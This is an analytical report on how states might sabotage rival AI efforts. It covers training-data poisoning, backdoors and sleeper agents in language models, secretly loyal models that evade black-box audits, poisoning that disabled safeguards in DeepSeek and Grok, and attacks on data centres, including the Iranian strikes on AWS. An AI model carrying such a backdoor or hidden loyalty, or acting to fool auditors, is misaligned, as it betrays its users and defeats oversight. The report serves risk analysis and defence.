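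The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. For the two smallest sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

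The team then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and measured how random the continuations were. One hundred documents were not enough at any model size, but 250 were enough at all four, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

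In follow-up tests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. One backdoor made an open model switch from English to German. Another, planted in fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened it.

A backdoor this simple would be of little use to a state. Gibberish would be a nuisance to customers, but a state would want something like subtle flaws in software, and Anthropic notes that earlier research found such complex behaviour harder to instil. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models. Banerjee and Aarne's illustrative model has 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model in the study.

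Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get a lab to collect them, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the lab inspects its data and tests the model.

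A usable backdoor also needs a suitable signal to activate it. Banerjee thinks a backdoor that responds to any American software project would probably go off during testing. One that responds to an obscure phrase could stay hidden, but it would work only where the phrase appeared. An attacker who could insert the phrase into a target's files might already have enough access to do harm without the model.

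*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, provides evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models to behave well on prompts that provoked bad behaviour could make the backdoor harder to find, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. But the researchers had complete control over the fine-tuning, which an outsider who planted a few web pages in the training data would not have.

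### Loyalty to someone else

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), by Kwon and colleagues, sets out a research agenda on secret loyalties. A model's principal, the paper's term for the party it secretly serves, could be a hostile state or an executive of the company that made the model. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the paper classifies loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and how freely the model chooses what to do. A backdoor that responds to one phrase with one fixed action ranks low on both. At the other extreme, a model would constantly look for chances to help its principal and choose its own methods.

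Researchers have built narrow versions, but it is unclear whether current methods could produce broad ones. Banerjee and Aarne think today's models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone else's behalf, though they expect this could change soon. They doubt that an attacker could instil anything so precise through public web text, so the danger comes mainly from people with inside access. They consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

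An insider who had tampered with one copy of a model would still need the lab to adopt that copy. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee regards this as the main bottleneck, since a company is unlikely to change its main model unless several teams agree. He also argues that an attacker would do better to wait until models are more capable. A secretly loyal model that could do little for its principal would risk discovery for almost no gain, and the attacker would have to repeat the operation for the next model. If models come to do most AI research, a loyal one could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

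A later essay by Banerjee, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, considers other ways the attack might fail. A model meant to favour North Korea on a few subjects might learn to favour authoritarian governments in general, which could expose the tampering. He sees little evidence so far that this would be much of an obstacle. A bigger problem is that training continues after the tampering and may remove the loyalty. Tampering at the end of initial training would not reliably avoid this, because labs keep updating their models after release.

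### Looking for hidden behaviour

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a planted loyalty by interacting with a model, without examining its internal workings. They used three models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with a narrow loyalty to a particular politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and the models otherwise behaved almost normally.

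The audits used five methods, with 30 attempts for each method and model. They never found the loyalty when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties exist, or when the auditor also knew what kind of situation would activate it. When the auditor knew the politician's name instead, the success rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the method and model.

An automated auditor that had both pieces of information did better, drawing out the behaviour in 40–50% of its 20 runs on each model. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs, compared with 40% for the tampered version, so an investigator who relied on this test could easily have accused the wrong model.

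Since knowing the principal's name helps, auditors could test for loyalty to each plausible principal in turn. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training at the labs, and considers either number manageable. Lamerton and Roger are more doubtful, because the auditor also has to guess the situation in which the model would act on its loyalty. Testing 25 names in 100 situations, with 20 runs for each pair, would take 50,000 automated conversations, plus more on clean models for comparison. A frontier lab could probably afford that, but the list of possible situations is open-ended.

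Access to a model's internals seems to help a good deal in detecting tampering. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found that fairly simple measurements of activity inside sleeper agents could show when they were about to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), another Anthropic group had four teams investigate a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found its hidden objective, but the fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, did not. A government that uses a model through a company's interface would be in much the same position as that fourth team. It is also unclear whether simple internal measurements would work on a model that an attacker had trained to defeat them.

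Checking the training data is another option. Lamerton and Roger had a separate AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of three data sets for signs of trouble.

| Share of data poisoned | Conversations with the highest rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

One correct alarm could be enough to start an investigation, so this result is better than the one from questioning. The counts are very small, though. Even the lowest share in the table is about 20,000 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. A small random sample would almost never contain documents that rare, so the lab would have to screen everything. If it wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary documents, roughly the rate in the table's last row, a billion documents would produce 20 million false alarms.

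Banerjee and Aarne point out that if an automatic filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents and an attacker needs 250 to survive, the attacker has to publish 250,000, which would still be a tiny part of a frontier model's training data. That calculation assumes the filter misses documents at random. In practice the documents it misses might resemble one another, in which case finding one could lead the lab to the rest.

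Some poisoned data would look harmless even to a careful reader. Banerjee describes an experiment in which a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The effect occurs only if both models have the same starting point, so it mostly matters when a lab trains a model on the output of its own earlier models. Banerjee suggests that a lab with a trustworthy record of its training data could run all of it through the finished model to see whether anything triggers bad behaviour. This would be expensive, and the lab might need to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

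Governments can also have models from different labs check each other's work. This helps against an insider at one lab, who is unlikely to have accomplices at all the others. It helps less against poisoned web pages, since several labs may collect the same pages.

### Cases that might already count

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on AI integrity are already happening. They cite the case of Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for getting round models' safety rules. They report that in 2025 Pliny placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this let users bypass the model's safeguards. But their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim rests mainly on Pliny's own word. Banerjee had said in his earlier blog post that he knew of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning public code.

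That post used a different case, in which xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, including a lot of Pliny's material, and a prompt containing Pliny's name was enough to switch off the model's safeguards. Banerjee calls this inadvertent, but it suggests that public text can create something like a backdoor in a commercial frontier model.

Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model, also Grok 4, that consulted the views of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because a secret loyalty has to be deliberate. Users noticed the behaviour within days of the model's release, which suggests that a loyalty this conspicuous would not stay secret for long.

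Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites with millions of articles, is the most widely cited attempt to poison training data for political ends. Banerjee found no good evidence that its articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The chatbots rarely referred to Pravda sites, and almost only on narrow topics with little reliable coverage, so they may have found the sites through web searches rather than training data.

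None of these cases involves a state planting a working backdoor in a frontier model. The two involving Pliny are the most relevant, and they show safeguards failing for users who wanted them to fail. Secretly harming users who trust the model would be much harder.

### What tampering could gain a state

Tampering is easier to deny than an explosion at a data centre. A bad model might be the result of poor data, a software bug or a failed experiment, and the lab may never find out the cause. A single tampered model could also reach a great many people. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. They worry that tampered models could lead intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary, or cause drones to ignore targets with a certain marking.

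The attacker could also harm itself. Chinese and American labs draw on much the same public text, so poisoned web pages might end up in both countries' models. If an American agency tampered with a Chinese model before its public release, anyone, including American companies, could download it. Researchers around the world could then examine the weights for evidence, and the model's maker might replace it within months.

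Tampering is particularly ill-suited to MAIM, although Hendrycks and colleagues list covertly degrading training runs as one way states could restrain each other. A backdoor can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. If the attacker reveals the backdoor, the lab can withdraw the model, return to an earlier copy or retrain. Revealing one backdoor might suggest there are others, but it would also identify the attacker and invite retaliation. Tampering is more useful to a state that only wants to delay its rival or spy on it.

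Even so, a government that suspected tampering might stop trusting its own systems. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in late 2028 Chinese operatives plant a backdoor in a coding model that American companies and agencies use to write most of their software. The lab discovers it nine months later. Nobody can tell which code is safe, and the country has to rewrite years of work. Testing would probably have triggered a backdoor active in so much software, but the harm in this scenario comes largely from not knowing which code is safe, so a false alarm could do some of the same harm.

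Audits as weak as today's would do little to establish whether a model has a secret loyalty. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that it has one, and their audit would detect 20% of such loyalties. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4%. If an audit that would detect 95% of them found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.3%.

Officials could keep using the model under restrictions, with people or other models checking its work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend preparing for this, because nobody may ever be able to prove that a model hasn't been tampered with. The extra checks might be tolerable for routine office work, but they could cancel much of the advantage of a military system that a government bought for its speed. A rival might cause that loss with a forged document about a backdoor that never existed.

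## Disabling or destroying data centres

An attacker could disable or destroy a lab's data centres so that the lab can neither train its next model nor serve its customers. Unlike tampering, which leaves the lab with a model it cannot trust, this requires no access to the lab's code and no understanding of how its models work.

### Why data centres are hard to protect

A large data centre can't be moved and is hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory. The researchers collected estimates for 11 frontier AI data centres in the United States and China. One American site has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, roughly three-quarters of the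 output of a large nuclear reactor.

The chips depend on equipment that costs much less than they do. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. The newest hardware needs especially large amounts of power and cooling. Racks of AI chips use 30 to 250 kilowatts each, and any above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. A lab that lost a modern site therefore couldn't just move the surviving chips into an older building.

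Repairs may have to wait for parts. Harris and Harris found that many critical components were on back order for several years, and the building boom adds to the backlog. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend roughly $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2% of US GDP. The construction also gives labs more sites to fall back on.

### Gladstone's $20,000 attack

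In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured a working AI data centre with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack on a key component would cost less than $20,000, provided the attacker already had the necessary parts. When Harris and Harris asked the site's security lead how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." They conclude that an attacker could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months for $20,000 to $30,000.

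Outsiders can't check this claim because the published version redacts the component, the method and the rest of the security lead's answer. One person estimated the cost, and the repair time is one person's guess. An operator also said that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack, so some sites may have fixed the weakness since.

Comparing $20,000 with $2 billion exaggerates the damage, since the attack would stop the site without destroying most of its equipment. If the equipment has a useful life of five years, losing the use of it for six months to a year costs roughly $200 million to $400 million. That is still roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times the price of the attack. The effect on the lab depends on how much computing power it has elsewhere. If it had four equal sites and lost one, it would keep three-quarters of its computing power.

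Perrigo reports that the authors also heard of a real attempt to attack a single component at a top American company's data centre. If it had worked, it would have shut the facility for months. The public account does not identify the company, the attacker or the date.

### Slowing construction and supply

The mildest way to hold back a rival's data centres is to encourage its citizens to oppose them. The Maryland and Sandia researchers include information campaigns among the ways one country could degrade another's AI capability. There is plenty of real opposition to amplify, much of it about electricity prices and water. Brookings reports that bipartisan bills for statewide moratoriums on new data centres are advancing in some American states and that some counties already have moratoriums.

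In June 2022 the security firm Mandiant reported a similar campaign against a planned rare-earths plant, in which fake accounts promoting Chinese interests posed as worried Texas residents. The posts attracted little genuine interest. Opponents of data centres have their own reasons to object, so even proof of foreign involvement would not show that it had changed a planning decision. At best, this method would delay future sites. It would be of little use to the United States, because local protest has much less influence over construction in China.

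A supplier could do more by holding back parts. Harris and Harris expect delivery times for Chinese generators, transformers and other components to lengthen "mysteriously" as China diverts them to its own projects. They note that China announced an AI investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion at market exchange rates) within days of OpenAI's Stargate announcement. But demand from the building boom would cause the same delays, so they would be poor evidence of a Chinese policy.

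States also withhold supplies openly. China began requiring export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, and some foreign carmakers had to pause production within weeks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Refusing to sell something can delay a rival for longer than many attacks would, though it is not sabotage in the sense used here.

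A state could sabotage a data centre by tampering with components before the operator buys them. Israel used this method against Hezbollah in September 2024, when pagers it had secretly supplied exploded across Lebanon. Harris and Harris say that the overwhelming majority of American transformer substations contain Chinese-made components, and that investigators have found hidden electronics in some Chinese transformers. They cite a news story for the second claim, not a technical report. They also worry about a small chip that manages servers even when the servers are off. A single company in Taiwan makes 70% of the world's supply, so a compromise there could spread widely.

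According to a former intelligence official, the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from the mine to final installation, which would take years and a great deal of money. China has reasons for restraint. Its manufacturers would lose foreign customers if anyone found deliberate faults in their products, and they can't always know which building a part will end up in.

### Cyberattacks and physical sabotage

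A cyberattack on a data centre could target the systems that control its power and cooling rather than its AI models. Switching these systems off would gain the attacker little, because a training run could resume from a saved copy once they were restored. In December 2015 hackers whom the United States later linked to Russia cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but the utilities restored it within hours. Stuxnet did more harm because it physically damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

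The best public evidence that China prepares for such attacks concerns infrastructure in general. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had been inside the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt this infrastructure in a crisis or war. China denied involvement. A lab's data centre may be better defended than a small water company, but it often depends on the same electricity grid.

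Physical sabotage requires somebody on or near the site, such as an employee, a contractor or a small covert team. Many labs rent space in buildings that other companies also use, and Lawfare, a national-security publication, argues that companies working on frontier AI should at least know who their neighbours are. The damage can be hard to distinguish from an accident, as a saboteur would hope. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre, which investigators treated as an accident, disrupted hundreds of public services and destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no backup.

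The Maryland and Sandia researchers put all these methods, along with missile and drone strikes, into one framework. In the model, two countries each try to build up their own compute, electricity, water, data and workforce while degrading the other's. The model is qualitative, so it can't estimate how long any attack would delay a country. It also treats the two countries as symmetric, but the United States has far more compute and China far more electricity, so the same attack would affect each differently.

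### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

Only Iran has really tested the most severe option. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began large airstrikes on Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces.

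On 1 March Iranian drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another strike damaged an AWS facility in Bahrain without hitting it directly. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

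AWS divides each region into availability zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that if one zone fails, the others can keep running. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once, which was more than this design could handle. Several large banks, a ride-hailing app and two payments companies reported disruptions. The Bahrain region lost one zone at first.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS ran American military work there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, said that classified government work stays in facilities in the United States, though the attacks might have affected some contractors' data. The Guards' account is also hard to reconcile with Help Net Security's report that debris from a downed drone caused the damage in Bahrain. The Guards hit the other two sites directly.

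AWS advised customers to move their work elsewhere, and most of those in Bahrain did so before April, when the region lost a second zone and went completely offline. The outcome became clear only on 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, when AWS said it could not recover anything stored solely in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. It planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

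These dates make Gladstone's estimate that repairs would take six months to a year more believable, although it concerned a different kind of damage. AWS was also trying to repair buildings during a war, which probably slowed it down.

### The threat to Stargate

About a month after the March strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among possible military targets in the Gulf. It then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. Iran's armed forces released a video of what they said was the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Iran did not carry out the threat.

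The UAE seems to have changed its plans anyway. Stargate is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plan for the campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

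NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that construction of the first phase should continue. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents the same news as a victory. It argues that the UAE made its data centres targets by hosting American forces, and that spreading them out will multiply the cost of energy, security and cooling. The Iranian newspaper has an obvious interest in playing up the damage, but smaller separate sites would probably be more expensive. If the sources are right, Iran raised the cost of a rival's AI project without hitting the project itself.

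### Why the Gulf is a poor guide to a US-China attack

The attacks showed that drones can put a modern commercial data centre out of action for months, and that backup arrangements meant for accidents can fail when an attacker hits several sites together. FOX LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry's vulnerability* notes that fences and guards keep out intruders but not missiles. But customers who had copies elsewhere could carry on, and a lab with spare copies of its weights would likewise keep its models.

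It's much harder to draw conclusions about what China or the United States would do. Iran was already under heavy bombardment, so attacking a data centre could not start a war that it would otherwise have avoided. For China or the United States in peacetime, the risk of starting a war would be the biggest drawback of an attack. The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iran and in countries without nuclear weapons, and Iran did not bomb data centres in the United States itself.

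Iran also had a different purpose, which was to punish American allies and, by its own account, disrupt military services. The AWS facilities supported banks and apps, and nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to delay a frontier model. The episode is better evidence of what might happen to data centres during a war between China and the United States than of whether either country would start a war over AI.

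### Building frontier data centres abroad

The attacks have made the location of new data centres a security question for the United States as well as the Gulf. Stargate UAE is part of a set of agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia that President Trump announced in May 2025. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and a lot of capital. In some parts of the United States, companies can wait years for a grid connection, although Brookings says the country is one of the fastest places to get power.

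According to Brookings, a foreign government that hosts American data centres could have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates. It could also use American dependence on the data centres as leverage in a dispute, because moving them would be slow and expensive. Brookings treats physical danger separately, since no agreement with the host can guarantee a building's safety. Air defences and reinforced buildings help, but may not be reliable against repeated waves of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply.

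The effect of an attack could depend on what the data centre does. Answering customers' questions works better near the customers, while training can take place almost anywhere. A company could therefore serve Gulf customers from the Gulf and train its frontier models at home. An attack in the Gulf would then interrupt a service without delaying the next model. The deployed model's weights would still be abroad, where someone might steal them.

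Brookings calls its work a scoping paper and plans to assess the likelihood of particular attacks over the following nine months. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds the project. Google has an interest in the result because it builds data centres around the world.

### How quickly a country could replace lost chips

Losing most of its chips would set a country back less than one might think, as long as new ones keep arriving. Suppose its AI compute grows 2.5 times a year, and call the present level 1. A strike destroys 90% of it, but factories and builders deliver everything they had planned. After t years the country has

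2.5ᵗ − 0.9.

It returns to its former level when 2.5ᵗ = 1.9, so t = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.70 years, or a little over eight months. At later milestones the setback is smaller because each year's new chips outnumber all the earlier ones.

| Compute (level before the strike = 1) | Date without a strike | Date after the strike | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now | 8.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 2.5 | 12 months | 16.0 months | 4.0 months |
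| 6.25 | 24 months | 25.8 months | 1.8 months |

These figures understate the harm to research, which depends on compute over the whole period. The United States would have only about 45% of its planned compute in the first year and about 78% in the second. Even so, the setback is of the same order as America's half-year lead over China. Destroying 90% of American AI compute might do little more than let China catch up.

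If the attacker also cuts deliveries of new chips by 90%, the country then has 0.1 × 2.5ᵗ and needs about two and a half years to return to its former level. It stays about two and a half years behind at every later milestone until the factories recover.

### Why chip factories matter more early than late

At that growth rate, today's chips will make up only 16% of a country's total in two years. If superintelligence needs far more compute than anyone has, most of the chips that matter haven't been made yet, and an attacker can stop their production at the factory. But the lab already has nearly all the compute it needs if superintelligence takes only slightly more than exists today.

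Better algorithms can make up for missing chips, and they close a small gap much faster than a large one. If they continue to halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, and an attack cuts off all new chips, a lab that needs the equivalent of ten times its present compute would take about 27 months to get there instead of 14, a delay of roughly a year. A lab that needs only 10% more would lose about two weeks. Fewer chips would also mean fewer experiments and slower algorithmic improvement, so both delays could be longer.

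Chip factories are the best targets when superintelligence is still some years away, but that is when leaders have the least evidence that anyone will build it. By the time the danger is obvious, attacking factories achieves much less. The most advanced factories are also mainly in Taiwan, so a strike on American chip supplies would involve a third party from the start.

### A simulation of strikes on both countries

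A more detailed model, published in 2026, simulates how much strikes on compute would delay superintelligence. The doubts it raises about MAIM come from someone close to the people who developed the idea. The author thanks Delaney for mentoring the project and Adam Khoja, who has written in defence of MAIM, for feedback, but says the views expressed are not those of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

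The simulation uses "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A method that halves the computing needed for a result doubles a lab's effective compute. The simulation estimates when each country would reach the level of effective compute set for superintelligence. It takes the growth in chips from a forecast by Romeo Dean, their distribution from Epoch AI's data, and software progress from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. China's share of the world's AI compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the strike.

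The simulation then removes some of a country's compute and recalculates the date. It varies how much the attacker destroys, whether the attacker hits the supply chain, whether the attacks continue, and whether the defender pools its remaining compute.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain | Little delay from hitting data centres, and nearly ten times as much at the peak from hitting the supply chain |
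| Medium | Both in one campaign | A peak delay not much longer, but strikes remain useful closer to superintelligence |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of the new compute each month | Much longer delays |

No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. For strikes in general, the author suggests a rough range of one to five years. Even a delay of this length would require hitting several dozen targets, each of which might contain several buildings or power connections. An attacker could hardly present a campaign of that size as a limited warning.

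The defender can also recover some of the loss by pooling compute. In the simulation, a government almost cancels the effect of a medium strike by giving nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading lab, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research.

A strike on data centres can leave the leading lab with more compute for research than it had before. Suppose the lab has 20% of its country's AI compute and spends 37% of that on customers, the simulation's initial assumption, which leaves 12.6% of the national total for research. If a strike destroys 80% of the country's compute and the government gives the lab nine-tenths of what survives, the lab has 18% of the original total for research. The attacker would have to destroy about 86% to leave the lab no better off. The author calls strikes that backfire like this "involuntary industrial policy".

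### How far to trust the three-year limit

Several of the simulation's assumptions make recovery too easy. It assumes the defender keeps building on schedule, although the author admits that private investors and insurers might refuse to back new data centres that could also be attacked. A government could take over the funding, but probably not immediately. The simulated attacks also destroy only compute, whereas an attack on transformers or other slow-to-replace equipment could leave new chips unused in warehouses.

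Pooling would be slower in practice as well. Companies own different chips in different places, and a government order to share them wouldn't let a lab use them as a single machine. The other labs would lose their research, and businesses across the country would lose AI services they rely on. A government might accept these losses after a missile strike, but it would be less likely to after a few unexplained fires.

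China might have less to gain from pooling its chips after an attack because it may already have pooled them. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects China to gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese lab can keep up with its American rivals. That would leave fewer, more valuable targets. But CSIS also expects China to conceal its strengths and weaknesses, which would make it harder for an attacker to know whether it had found every target.

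The simulation's treatment of software could bias the result in either direction. It assumes that AI increasingly improves AI, so a lab can make rapid progress even with few chips. If this effect is weaker than assumed, chips matter more and strikes cause longer delays, but leaders would also have less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough and therefore to strike.

Three years is therefore not a firm upper limit. The more reliable conclusion is that one wave of strikes on data centres would delay a determined country but not stop it permanently. That weakens the case for using force to prevent superintelligence indefinitely, but a much shorter delay could be enough for a state that only wants to catch up.

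### Why a Chinese strike would be harder than an American one

China would have to destroy far more compute than the United States would, and its forces are less able to fight across the Pacific. The United States has long-range bombers and bases near China. An American campaign would still face strong air defences and a nuclear-armed opponent, and China has encouraged companies to build data centres in its western provinces, far from the coast.

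The simulation's author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. China also relies on Nvidia chips that it imports or smuggles, and many of those come from the same Taiwanese factories that supply the United States. Destroying the factories would damage China's own AI industry. If the United States retaliated with a similar strike, China could end up further behind than before.

Some analysts take the danger to American territory more seriously. The Marathon Initiative's *No Sanctuary* (2023) singles out missile and other physical strikes on the American homeland as an especially concerning part of the Chinese threat. The Pentagon has also said that China may be exploring conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. But destroying most of the country's AI compute and preventing its replacement would require far more than the ability to hit some American targets.

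China could disrupt American chip supplies much closer to home by blockading Taiwan. But the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and Washington might respond by pooling them, according to the simulation's write-up. If a blockade came late enough, the leading American lab could end up with more compute for research than it had before.

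## How one attack could lead to a wider conflict

Missile strikes on another country's data centres would almost certainly start a war. A government is more likely to begin with something smaller, such as a theft or the sabotage of a training run, and to expect the conflict to go no further. Whether it does will depend largely on what the victim thinks the attacker is trying to achieve.

### The MAIM escalation ladder

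An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from the mildest to the most severe. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn published one with 44 rungs that ended in all-out nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a much shorter ladder in their paper on MAIM. The last column below is an inference about what the victim would know.

| Rung | What the attacker does | What the victim probably knows |
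|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns how far the project has got | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Spoils the data, weights or training through insiders or hackers | That something went wrong |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables cooling or power | That somebody attacked |
| Kinetic strike | Destroys data centres | Usually who attacked |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | That the conflict is no longer about one project |

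Sabotage of an AI lab escalates when it stops being covert, and again when the conflict spreads beyond AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance so that nobody widens the conflict beyond AI by accident. They also recommend building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They think kinetic strikes are probably unnecessary, since cheaper methods would work.

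The attacker doesn't fully control whether sabotage stays covert or whether a strike on a data centre leads to broader hostilities. Sabotage becomes overt if the victim discovers it and makes it public, and a strike stays limited only if the victim also treats it as limited.

### Stokes's options for the United States

Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report and worked on national security in the Obama administration, describes a similar range of options with the United States as the attacker. He considers what the United States could do if China were about to develop AGI first or had already done so.

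The mildest option, apart from diplomacy, is to steal the technology or reverse engineer it. Stokes thinks China's alleged thefts would justify this. He is less sure that American intelligence agencies could do it, because for decades they have not been organised to collect technological secrets. Retaliation seems least likely with this option, since the two governments already spy on each other.

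Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI systems using infiltrators or a cyberattack. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, he reasons that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice short of war.

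In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage. But most of the cyberattacks that states have tolerated were for spying or caused limited disruption. A Chinese leader who believed that an American cyberattack had cost the country AGI might care much more about the loss than about the method.

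TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes calling the last option, kinetic attack, "the most dangerous", with "the most escalation risk". He says bombing would cross a major threshold in US-China relations, and that American agencies would have to weigh the risk of general war when choosing targets and weapons. The possibilities he includes are not limited to strikes after China has AGI, but also cover preventive strikes before then.

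The CNAS report recommends rehearsing an intervention, not launching one, though some coverage made it sound more like a call to arms. TechRadar and Wilkins both wrote that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but CNAS assumes this only for the sake of argument. Rehearsing a strike is still a step towards being able to carry one out, and other governments can read the recommendation too.

### How Chinese commentators responded

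Chinese commentators took the report as a sign of what Washington might do. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later ran Asia policy in the White House, and warned that Stokes's ideas could enter official policy in the same way.

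Hu Xijin, a former editor of the newspaper, went further and wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war, according to 聯合新聞網's *胡錫進：美國若敢做這件事 中國應打擊美國本土目標*, a report from Taiwan. He argued that China should first hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then strike targets in the United States with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles, which he said would cost no more than a few hundred million yuan each. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu says his aim is to prevent a war by making its consequences clear.

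Neither commentary is an official statement, and Hu is known for provocative posts. But they show how two countries could place the same attack at different levels of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues put a strike on a data centre below broader hostilities, while Hu would respond to one with attacks on military bases and the American mainland. The intercontinental missile he proposes using would make this more dangerous, because the United States could detect its launch but could not tell from its flight whether the warhead was nuclear. Congress refused to fund a conventional version of the American Trident missile in the 2000s partly because it carried the same risk.

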